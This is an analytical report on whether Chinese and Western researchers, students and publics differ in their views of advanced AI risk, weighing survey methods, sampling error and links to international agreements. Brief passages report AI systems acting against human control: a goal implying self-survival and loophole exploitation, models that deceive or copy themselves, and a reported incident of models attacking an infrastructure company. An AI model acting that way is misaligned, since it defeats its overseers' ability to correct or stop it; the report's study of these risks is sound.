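# Chinese and Western Attitudes to Advanced AI, and What the Differences Mean for International Coordination

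## What is being compared, and why it might matter

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), so an international limit on the most powerful systems would have little effect unless both took part. Journalists, researchers and officials often say that the two countries view AI differently. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, gives the popular version: computer scientists in Silicon Valley worry about an AI that nobody can stop, while officials in Beijing could cut the power, shut down the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. In a more careful account, *China is scared of AI* (2026), Kyle Chan writes that Chinese political leaders and company founders do not warn of human extinction as some American executives have. Chinese policymakers worry more about faked videos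 of leaders, emotional dependence on chatbots and social unrest.

This common claim has at least three parts, and each needs its own test.

1. Chinese researchers see less risk in advanced AI than Western researchers do. A survey that put the same question to both could check this.
2. Chinese researchers have different ambitions for AI. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) describes American companies as chasing the most capable systems with the best chips, and Chinese companies as seeking wide adoption of cheaper, open ones. What laboratories build and publish is better evidence here than opinion polls.
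3. Chinese researchers prefer the state to govern AI. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* treats it as a basic difference that the Chinese government imposes many safeguards itself, where American ones depend more on company promises. But that is a fact about how China regulates. A researcher can live under state rules and want fewer of them.

These views don't always go together. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely may still want to build the most powerful system first, and someone who thinks it is remote may still want a licensing law. Not everyone accepts the claim about risk, either. *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, describes two opposite stories that people tell. One is that China is intrinsically less concerned about AI risk, and the other is that it has recently come to embrace safety. The second story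 resurfaces once or twice a year, usually after a speech by President Xi Jinping or a new diplomatic initiative.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, though sources define it differently. In 2024, a group of US senators conceded that there was no wide agreement on the definition or the threshold. Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote the senators in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, which collects public statements from the two countries.

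Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Since September 2026 the US government has also used the word for AI in general. Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) reports that the White House calls its new talks with Beijing a "Super Intelligence" dialogue. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs, gives the impression that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. That difference matters to the comparison because an engineer who expects human-level systems and nothing far beyond them has less reason to fear being overpowered.

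A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. In 2023 testimony to the US Senate, reproduced by Wasil and Durgin, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described one way this could happen, in which a powerful system has a goal that implies its own survival and exploits a loophole that its designers missed. The same collection includes a Chinese standards committee's instruction that companies be cautious with any model that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself.

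Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People can lose control of an AI system without consequences that severe. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company. Chan counts this among the American breakouts that Chinese officials have watched closely. It was a failure of control, but it didn't threaten humanity's survival. A person can worry a good deal about such failures while dismissing talk of extinction.

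Race dynamics means the pressure on rivals to develop faster and take less care because each fears that the other will get ahead.

### Whose attitudes

"China" in the common claim may mean the general public, university students, AI researchers, company heads or government officials. These groups know different things and answer to different people, so a finding about one is weak evidence about another.

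Britain offers an example. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues set a worldwide survey of 4,260 AI researchers beside polls of the British public. Only 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28% of the public. Yet the two groups chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Someone who guessed the researchers' views from the public's would have been wrong about the balance and right about the dangers. (The comparison is loose, since one sample was global and the other national, though the British researchers did not differ much from the rest.)

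The views of citizens and officials can diverge further. Corvino, who helped run a survey of Chinese students, argues that the views of Chinese citizens and the Communist Party need not move together, and sometimes move in opposite directions, as when the government sacrifices personal freedom for national security. Students at elite universities are an even narrower group. Some will become researchers or officials, but they do not yet have to meet a laboratory's deadlines or a ministry's growth target.

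Opinion within one group can also change quickly. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, asked American and Chinese policy specialists in early 2024 to rank seven risks from AI. The Chinese specialists ranked the effect on jobs sixth. About a year later some of them had changed their minds, he recalls in Grace Shao's interview *Matt Sheehan on China’s AI Policies*. Two of his contacts traced the change to events in Wuhan, where a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian days after a taxi company had publicly complained about lost livelihoods. Shao doubted that the worry had spread much beyond educated people, and estimated that knowledge workers make up about 30% of the Chinese workforce. An informal ranking exercise is weak evidence, but it suggests that a survey from 2023 or 2024 may no longer describe even the people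 who answered it.

The word "Chinese" needs as much care, because it can describe researchers who were born in China, studied there or work there now. Wasil and Durgin cite a count by origin, in which 26% of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 came from China and 28% from the United States. O'Donovan and colleagues grouped people by where they worked, and 8% of those who named a country worked in China. They sent their questionnaire, which was in English, only to researchers who had published papers in English. This probably favoured people with foreign contacts.

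Many AI careers span both China and the West. A Chinese-born engineer in California could be counted in either group. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent figures, notes that Zhou Bowen spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States before he came to lead a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai. Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, spent two years at an American university. Scientists like these are the easiest for foreigners to quote, and their views may be closer to Western ones than those of their colleagues are.

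"The West" here means the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and close allies, which do not agree with one another. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts China's "mission" language about AI with a single Western habit of framing it as a risk. It cites both the American AI Bill of Rights of 2022 and the EU's AI Act, although only the second is legally binding. Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that Americans stress existential risks from frontier models, while Europeans stress ethics and trustworthiness. This description of Americans fits the country's AI laboratories better than its government at the time. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

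Dong also warns that governments and companies have reason to use official statements to name the dangers that suit them, because whoever defines the main risk also shapes the rules and gains from them commercially.

### The institutions

The main American laboratories are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their products in China and argue that the United States must protect its lead, though both also call for cooperation with China on safety.

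On the Chinese side, DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with its R1 model. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, competes with both. Alibaba and Tencent are large internet companies with AI laboratories. Chan judges that the models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot are nearly as powerful as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Several Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

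Several Chinese institutions outside the companies recur in the debate. Tsinghua University is the country's leading school of science and engineering, and several of its best-known experts on AI risk work there, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed non-profit laboratory founded in 2018, built some of China's first large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Zhou heads, is also state-backed and does some of the country's most active research on AI safety. Concordia AI is an independent organisation in Beijing that works on safety and governance and explains Chinese work to foreigners. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia staff were already arguing against the view that China does not care about AI risk.

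The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) links Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others in a network that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

### From attitude to agreement

Derek Thompson, in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), describes an argument he often hears in conversations about AI safety. The argument is that America must slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot do so unless China does too. Since China will not slow down, America cannot either. This conclusion depends on the premise that China will not slow down, and Thompson reports that many clever people in the industry assert it just after admitting that they are not China experts.

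The attitudes of Chinese and American researchers could bear on that premise, but only if each of the following steps happens. Researchers must form a belief about the danger and convey it to officials, as advisers, committee members or witnesses. Officials must turn it into policy, weighing it against their other goals. The government must then accept a treaty commitment to a rival on the basis of that policy, and honor it even when doing so becomes burdensome.

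*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) gives the fullest account of how China makes AI rules. Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, a change in the world, such as the arrival of ChatGPT, creates a problem. Second, Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine how officials understand the problem and which answers they rule out. Third, scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies debate the remaining answers. For instance, academics and journalists who documented the conditions of food delivery workers brought protections for those workers into a 2021 regulation on algorithms. Fourth, ministries and agencies, often in competition, write the rules. Proposals move back and forth between the layers, and as of 2023 Sheehan saw little sign that Xi was directing AI rules in detail.

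So Chinese experts can influence policy, but it is much less certain that they can do so on frontier AI. Sheehan's cases concern online content and working conditions, and he finds that debate narrows as a subject becomes more politically sensitive. A limit on the country's most advanced technology would be very sensitive. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) argues that the experts behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership, citing a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025. But it also describes the group's outlook as a minority position in Chinese AI policy, and suggests that the government probably backs the group largely to gain a seat in international discussions.

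Events may have had as much influence as advisers. Chan notes that the head of China's main security agency gave a rare warning after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at cyberattacks. In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), Chan looks to climate policy for a precedent and argues that safety must become a domestic priority for Chinese policymakers rather than a foreign demand.

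The link is no stronger in the United States. Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to the Senate in 2023, and the administration at the time issued an executive order on AI and set up a safety institute. President Donald Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025. In September 2026 Amodei called for a collective slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Lee reports that Trump then denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy", China's foreign ministry dismissed the slowdown as "fearmongering", and the two presidents agreed that month to talk but not to slow anything down. Company heads are not a sample of researchers, but if the most prominent figures in the industry could not persuade their own government, a survey of their employees is, by itself, little evidence of what that government will sign.

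Researchers' influence over governments is therefore the weak step in the argument. Researchers in the two countries might agree about the danger without their governments signing a treaty. The governments might also sign one for reasons that have little to do with researchers. Neither wants terrorists to build a virus with AI, as Chan points out, or stray AI systems to hack its companies.

Attitudes may also affect whether an agreement is kept. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told Fox News that nobody could check whether China honoured a commitment on AI. If he is right, much depends on whether the people who carry out the agreement believe in it. Their private attitudes would matter less with good verification, meaning reliable ways for one party to check that another is keeping its word.

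### Four possible causes

If a difference in attitudes does exist, writers offer four kinds of explanation for it.

One is culture, meaning inherited ideas about machines, nature and the end of the world. The Straits Times report relies partly on this, and says doomsday warnings about AI feel "distinctly Western" to many in China.

Another is institutions. An analyst quoted in Actualno's *Защо Китай не се притеснява от AI апокалипсис?*, a Bulgarian summary of a CNN report, says that Americans expect large companies to escape control unless someone raises the alarm, while the Chinese public trusts the government to step in. Institutions also determine who can earn a living working on AI risk. ChinaTalk finds that independent AI safety work in China has almost no money and few jobs, which would keep the number of people voicing concern publicly low even if private concern were equal.

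Economic experience is a third possible explanation. People who use AI every day, and for whom new technology has mostly made life easier, may expect that to continue. The CNN report cites a Morgan Stanley survey in which 80% of Chinese respondents used AI at least weekly, against 54% of Americans.

The last is position in the race. Chan argues that because Chinese companies have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, they believe runaway self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can follow, is still far off. A company that is behind also has an obvious reason to dislike a slowdown.

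These causes can operate together. A cultural difference should persist for decades and show up among Chinese researchers who work abroad, but a difference that comes from China being behind in AI should shrink as Chinese models catch up, perhaps within the time it takes to negotiate a treaty.

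## Surveys of AI researchers

Several surveys have asked researchers in many countries the same questions about advanced AI, so they are the most direct test of the claim that Chinese researchers worry less. Few report results by region, and those that do mostly group respondents by where they earned their first degree, regardless of where they live now.

### When human-level AI will arrive

The oldest survey found the widest gap between regions. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They received 352 replies in May and June 2016, a response rate of 21%.

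Grace and colleagues asked researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached a 50% chance after 45 years.

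Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, while those from North American universities forecast the same chance within 74 years. The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, with 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

The gap between Asian and North American forecasts varied by task. Their dates for truck drivers differed by less than half a year. North Americans' dates were about ten years later for surgeons and retail sales staff, and 64 years later for the automation of every occupation. Forecasts also differed within the West. Of the three groups, Europeans gave the latest dates for truck drivers and surgeons, but the earliest for AI researchers' own jobs.

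The difference in predicted dates for high-level machine intelligence remained after Grace and colleagues controlled for gender, seniority, citations and question framing. So it is probably not because one group is younger or less established.

This result covers only when respondents expected human-level AI, not how much they worried about it. Someone who expects it in 30 years has, if anything, more reason to worry than someone who expects it in 74. The survey also asked how good or bad the outcome would be, and the median respondent gave a 5% probability to something as bad as human extinction, but the published results do not divide those answers by region. The forecasts are also ten years old. The 30-year forecast, made in 2016, implies human-level AI by 2046, which was far from the average view at the time but is close to what researchers worldwide have said since.

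Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that has repeated the survey three times. Its overview of the series, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, lists 738 respondents in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In that round, the date for a 50% chance was 2047, 13 years earlier than in 2022. The team had widened the pool from two publication venues to six, and 15% of the people it contacted took part. People who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates than the rest, as they had in 2016.

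AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the survey. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had moved again, to 2042. But the date was 2098 when the team asked when every occupation could be automated, which sounds like nearly the same question. Because wording alone can shift the answer by 56 years, the regional gap of 44 years looks less reliable than it first did. AI Impacts' overview does not break the 2024 results down by region, so the best regional comparison is still the one from 2023.

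### How likely a catastrophe is

The 2023 round is also the only one of these surveys to compare regions on the question most relevant to the common claim: how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among the subset of respondents who were asked, the median answer was 5% overall, 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe, and 10% for those who had studied in Asia.

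This is the opposite of what the common claim predicts. Answers to a second question, on the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, complicate this result. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, and the median share each group gave to each outcome was as follows.

| Outcome for humanity | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America | Studied elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
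| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

(The columns do not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

People who had studied in Asia were more hopeful about ordinary outcomes and no less worried about catastrophe. A Chinese engineer who speaks warmly of AI's benefits may put the same 5% chance on catastrophe as a gloomier colleague in California, so her optimism is easy to mistake for a lack of concern.

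Neither result is strong evidence on its own. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. "Asia" also includes India, Japan, South Korea and other countries, and the 2023 results give no separate figure for China. Still, if Chinese researchers were much less concerned than others, the Asian figures should show some sign of it, and they don't.

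Concern seems to have grown since 2023. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, the median answer to the general extinction question was 10% worldwide and the mean was 18.3%. If the regional medians from 2023 were right, researchers elsewhere may have been catching up with those who had studied in Asia. Alternatively, because the response rate had fallen by a third, the people who replied in 2024 may have been more worried than those who replied before.

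### Whom researchers trust

The closest evidence for the claim that Chinese researchers prefer the state to govern AI is a survey about trust. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a questionnaire sent to 3,030 conference authors in September and October 2019, of whom 524 (17%) answered at least part. Respondents rated how much they would trust various organisations to act in the public's best interests if those organisations could strongly shape advanced AI, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

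Respondents most trusted non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations, which scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Respondents trusted Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba less than every American technology company on the list except Facebook. They gave low scores to the American and Chinese governments and lower ones to the armed forces. Respondents who did their research in the United States gave its military 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the American public in an earlier poll. The public trusted the United Nations much less than the respondents did, giving it 1.06.

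Researchers with first degrees from China trusted both Chinese and Western companies more than those with American first degrees did, and their trust in the two differed less. The American-educated group also trusted the Chinese government and military significantly less. This only loosely fits the idea that researchers who grew up in China are more comfortable with Chinese state control, because someone can trust a government to act in the public interest without wanting it to license their work, and Zhang and colleagues did not ask about licensing.

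Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how important it was for technology companies and governments to "carefully manage" 13 issues over the next ten years. Reducing the risks of US-China competition came last, at 1.77 out of 3, while almost every other issue scored about 2.5. The American public had rated it 2.52. Zhang and colleagues caution that respondents may have thought the risks real but doubted that careful management by companies and governments would reduce them, so the low score should not be read as a sign that researchers thought the race unimportant.

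On this issue, respondents educated in China gave a higher score (2.26) than those educated in the United States (1.90) or Europe (1.59). The difference between the Chinese and American groups was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising given how few people rated each issue. Each respondent rated only five of the 13 issues, so at most about 200 people rated any one of them, and only a fraction of those had Chinese degrees. The survey took place three years before ChatGPT, when the race affected researchers' lives much less.

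These researchers would have been more inclined to trust an international scientific body than either country's government or companies. But this mostly reflects the views of people outside China. Zhang and colleagues had so few respondents doing research in China that they excluded them from the results on trust in the two countries' militaries.

### Why the question changes the answer

The University College London (UCL) survey seems to contradict the AI Impacts series. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to write down the one thing that worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 who answered, 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%).

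Yet when AI Impacts questioned researchers that December, 51% put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more.

Much of the contradiction is only apparent, because the surveys asked different kinds of question. An open question that allows one answer measures what respondents think of first, while a probability question measures how likely they think an event is once somebody has raised it. A researcher who is certain that AI will spread misinformation this year, and who sees a one in ten chance that it will destroy humanity at some point, could truthfully write "misinformation" on the first questionnaire and "10%" on the second. The UCL team also counted worries about alignment and control, another 4% of answers, separately from existential risk. Some of those respondents may have had something close to loss of control in mind.

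The UCL team also drew its sample from a much wider pool than AI Impacts, which wrote to researchers who had published at a few top venues. The UCL pool included engineers who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

The two teams disagree about which kind of question is better. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities assumes researchers have privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Some evidence supports this objection. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

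Grace defends her method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Everyone who completed the 2023 questionnaire answered two of four differently worded questions about extinction risk, and the median answer to each of the four was 5% or 10%. She also denies that the questionnaire steers people towards pessimistic answers. AI Impacts says that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

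Both objections have some merit, but both methods are valid. The probabilities are too unreliable to use as forecasts, but they can show whether one group is more worried than another if both groups were asked the same question in the same words. Answers to open questions are a better guide to what researchers will bring up unprompted when an official asks them for advice.

A small poll shows the same mixture in a single sample. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, says that the technology site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Most thought the main dangers lay in how people would use AI, but 64% also found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. UCL's 3% might well be higher today, given how much has happened since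 the summer of 2024.

Comparisons between China and the West can mislead if they mix survey methods. If Chinese respondents answer an open question and Americans give a probability, the Americans will look far more frightened even if the two groups agree completely. The UCL data could in principle provide a fair comparison, since everyone answered the same questions. But O'Donovan and colleagues tested whether particular worries were associated with gender, sector, optimism, views of the public and belief that AGI is inevitable, and did not include country. Even if they had, a 3% share of the roughly 300 respondents working in China would be only about nine people.

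### Sampling error, and errors that a larger sample would not fix

Small numbers of Chinese respondents are a recurring problem, so it is worth working out how much they matter. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error on a percentage is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share who agree and n is the number of people asked. Suppose that half of the Chinese respondents agree with some statement. If there are 40 of them, the square root comes to 0.079 and the margin to about 15 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be anywhere between 35% and 65%. With 300 respondents the margin falls to about 6 points, giving a range from 44% to 56%.

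Comparing two countries is harder still, because both samples have sampling error. About 940 of the UCL respondents worked in the United States. Comparing them with 300 Chinese respondents would give a margin of error of roughly 6.5 percentage points on the difference between the two countries, and with 40 Chinese respondents it would be about 16. If 60% of American researchers and 50% of Chinese researchers favoured some limit on AI, a comparison using 300 Chinese respondents would probably detect the gap, but one using 40 would very likely miss it, and someone might then report that the two countries agree.

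The formula assumes that chance alone decides who ends up in the sample. In these surveys it does not.

The first limit on these samples is language. The venues that AI Impacts uses publish in English, as did everyone in the UCL sample. An engineer in Hangzhou who writes in Chinese, or who trains models and publishes nothing, has almost no chance of an invitation. Portfolio reports that the team behind the 2024 round thinks it probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies everywhere, not just in China, because those companies now publish less at those venues. Their researchers' attitudes would matter most if a government asked a laboratory to slow down.

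Self-selection is another problem, since most people who are invited don't take part. O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate as 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. The first figure counts the 7,595 of 99,516 invitees who opened the questionnaire, and the second counts only the 4,260 included in the final analysis.

Researchers can partly check for non-response bias. After the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up the backgrounds of 399 people who had not replied and found that 34% had studied in Asia, compared with 31% of those who replied, a difference small enough to be chance. The non-respondents were also more senior and more often cited. In 2023, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. These results are reassuring about who answered, but they don't show whether respondents and non-respondents hold similar views. For example, if worried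 researchers in America are keen to answer surveys about AI, while worried researchers in China are reluctant to give a foreign university their views in writing, the published gap between the two countries will be wrong even though each region's share of respondents looks right.

The last problem is that the surveys define "Chinese" differently. AI Impacts and Zhang and colleagues group respondents by where they earned their first degree, and Grace and colleagues noted in their 2017 paper that many of their Asian respondents were by then studying or working outside Asia. The UCL survey used place of work. Place of education is better for testing whether culture shapes attitudes, and place of work is better for predicting how people inside Chinese laboratories will behave.

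Separating the two would require comparing people who studied in China and stayed with people who studied there and left. A gap between those groups would point to the effects of institutions and working conditions, or to differences in who chooses to emigrate. None of the surveys above had enough respondents in China to make this comparison precisely.

### What the surveys have not measured

Surveys designed in China could reach people whom these miss. For instance, the Chinese researchers Zeng Yi and Sun Kang have run a survey on whether strong AI, meaning roughly human-level general AI, can and should be developed. Their questions address ambition more directly than those in the Western surveys. But comparing their results with those of AI Impacts would not directly show a difference between countries, because a yes or no on whether humanity should build strong AI does not translate into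 a probability of extinction.

None of the international surveys described above asked large samples of researchers in China and the West, including those at the leading companies, the same questions in Chinese and English. Nor do the surveys compare Chinese and Western researchers on whether they want to build superintelligence, whether they would accept a state licence for large training runs, or whether their view of a slowdown depends on what the other side does.

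AI Impacts has come closest to asking that last question. In 2023 it asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This is close to what a treaty would offer, because nobody would fall behind by slowing down. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. The regional comparisons from that round cover timing, overall outcomes and extinction, but not this question. AI Impacts recorded where respondents had studied, so it should be able to make the comparison from its existing data.

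## Surveys of students and the public

In large polls that ask the public in China and the West the same questions, people in China are much more optimistic about AI. In the 2026 AI Monitor, an annual poll by the market research company Ipsos, 85% of people in China said that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. Malay Mail (2026) gives 38% for the United States and 44% for Western Europe. There is less evidence on worry, trust and support for regulation, and some of it suggests the opposite.

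### Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities

*How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University. The students answered questions about extinction, a pause in AI development and cooperation with the United States.

Corvino and Li recruited students through each university's "Treehole", an online platform that only current students can use. Respondents gave their ID on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, which kept out bots and stopped one account from answering twice. Each received a randomly chosen payment of 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80). The survey also asked for each person's university, and Corvino and Li checked IP addresses to exclude outsiders. About 60% of respondents were men, which matched the researchers' estimate for the two universities, neither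 of which publishes the figure. But students chose whether to answer, so this was not a random sample even of these two universities.

Corvino and Li based their questions on existing polls, especially one of American adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and translated them into Chinese. They did not translate every term literally. For example, "transformative AI" became "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能), a more familiar phrase.

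Most of the students (80%) agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, while 7% disagreed. More men than women agreed (83% against 76%). The other answers are easier to judge alongside the American polls that Corvino and Li cite, most of which are from 2023.

| Question | Chinese students | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI for at least six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51–61% for, 19–25% against |
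| The government should regulate AI | 85% agree | 55–82% agree, depending on the poll |
| AI will become more intelligent than humans | 50% agree | 67% think it at least moderately likely |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agree | 44% think extinction very or somewhat likely |
| Worry little or not at all about AI's effects on their lives | 49% | 72% |
| Place of AI among possible causes of extinction | Last | Last |

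The first four rows mostly fit the common claim. The students were less keen on a pause and less inclined to believe that AI threatens humanity, and they strongly favoured state regulation. The last two rows do not fit the claim, because fewer students than American adults said that AI hardly worried them, and the American sample ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction, below dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics.

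When the students ranked the dangers of AI, existential risk placed much higher. It received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy (27%), and came third when Corvino and Li counted the full rankings. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a student may think nuclear war is more likely than AI to end humanity and still think extinction is among the worst things AI could cause.

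Support for regulating AI is weak evidence that people would accept a pause. Most of these students wanted the government to regulate AI, but more of them opposed a pause than supported one. The Center for Long-Term AI, which Zeng Yi runs in Beijing, found the same pattern in a separate Chinese sample. About 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, while 91% supported a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in social services.

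Corvino and Li asked students whether they agreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". About 61% disagreed and 26% agreed. Corvino and Li take this to mean that most students think cooperation is necessary for safety. That is the natural reading, but students who expected AI to be unsafe even with cooperation would also have disagreed, so the figure may overstate how many think cooperation would make AI safe.

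Corvino and Li found no American poll with the same question. In the most similar poll, 59% of American voters supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare. In another poll by the same institute, 71% of American adults disapproved of Nvidia selling its high-performance chips to China.

### How far the students can be compared with Americans

After the survey appeared, a reader asked how it could support the claim that Chinese students worry less than people in the United States and Europe, since it covered only China. Corvino replied that the claim also rested on other Chinese polls, which had consistently found low concern. He added that he and Li had translated Western questions closely so that they could compare the answers directly, but conceded that there was much less data from China.

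This reply deals with only part of the problem. Even closely translated questions did not always keep the same form. The survey company YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, while Corvino and Li report their students' answers to the matching question as agreement or disagreement. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans about extinction within a fixed number of years, it got lower figures than YouGov. YouGov and Rethink Priorities also asked about a pause soon after a widely publicised open letter had called for one in March 2023, while the students answered a year later.

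Age matters too, because the students were young and the Americans were adults of all ages. In *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a poll by the American public relations firm Edelman, 59% of people aged 18 to 34 in Britain trusted AI, compared with 18% of those over 55. The figures were 40% and 23% in the United States, and 88% and 86% in China. A fairer comparison, between Chinese students and young people in the West, would probably show a smaller but still substantial gap in optimism.

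The 85% support for regulating AI is hard to interpret without knowing how many Chinese students support regulation of other industries. If nine in ten would say that the government should regulate food delivery or video games, 85% for AI is unremarkable. Corvino said he knew of no Chinese survey that gave such a baseline.

### Optimism, excitement and worry

The longest series of comparable figures comes from Ipsos. In its 2022 poll, which Corvino and Li cite, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans said that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of data on AI, reports that the Chinese figure rose by nine points between 2022 and 2025, which would put it at about 87%. (Ipsos supplied the 2025 figures for China, but may not have published them itself.) The 2026 results were 85% and 38%, so the gap between the two countries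 has grown slightly since 2022, from 43 points to 47. Europeans have warmed to AI more than Americans have. Between 2022 and 2025, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France.

A second large poll, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and found a smaller gap. In China, 69% said that the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, against 35% in the United States, according to a New York Times report by Vivian Wang quoted in New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026). The American figure is close to Ipsos', but the Chinese one is about 18 points below what Ipsos found in the same year. The difference could come from the wording, since "risks" may sound more serious than "drawbacks", or from who was on each panel. The exact level of Chinese optimism is quite uncertain,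 but both polls put it far above the American level.

China and the United States are also near opposite ends of the range of national attitudes to AI. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that Americans were the most likely of any nationality in the 2026 AI Monitor to expect AI to make their country's economy worse, and finds similar nervousness in Canada, Australia and Britain. Optimism is not unique to China, as 70% of Malaysians saw more benefits than drawbacks.

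Stanford HAI found that excitement and nervousness about AI were not closely related across the countries that Ipsos polled in 2025. China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of the people in each said that AI products made them nervous, compared with 52% worldwide. A study by Sindermann and colleagues (2022) found that Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than German participants but did not differ from them in how much they feared it. The 2023 survey of researchers found a similar pattern.

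### Trust

Edelman polled about 1,000 people in each of five countries online in October 2025. The table leaves out Brazil, the fifth.

| | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI | 87% | 39% | 36% | 32% |
| Embrace its growing use | 54% | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| Reject its growing use | 10% | 42% | 46% | 49% |
| Expect "people like me" to be left behind by generative AI: poorest quarter | 36% | 59% | 71% | 65% |
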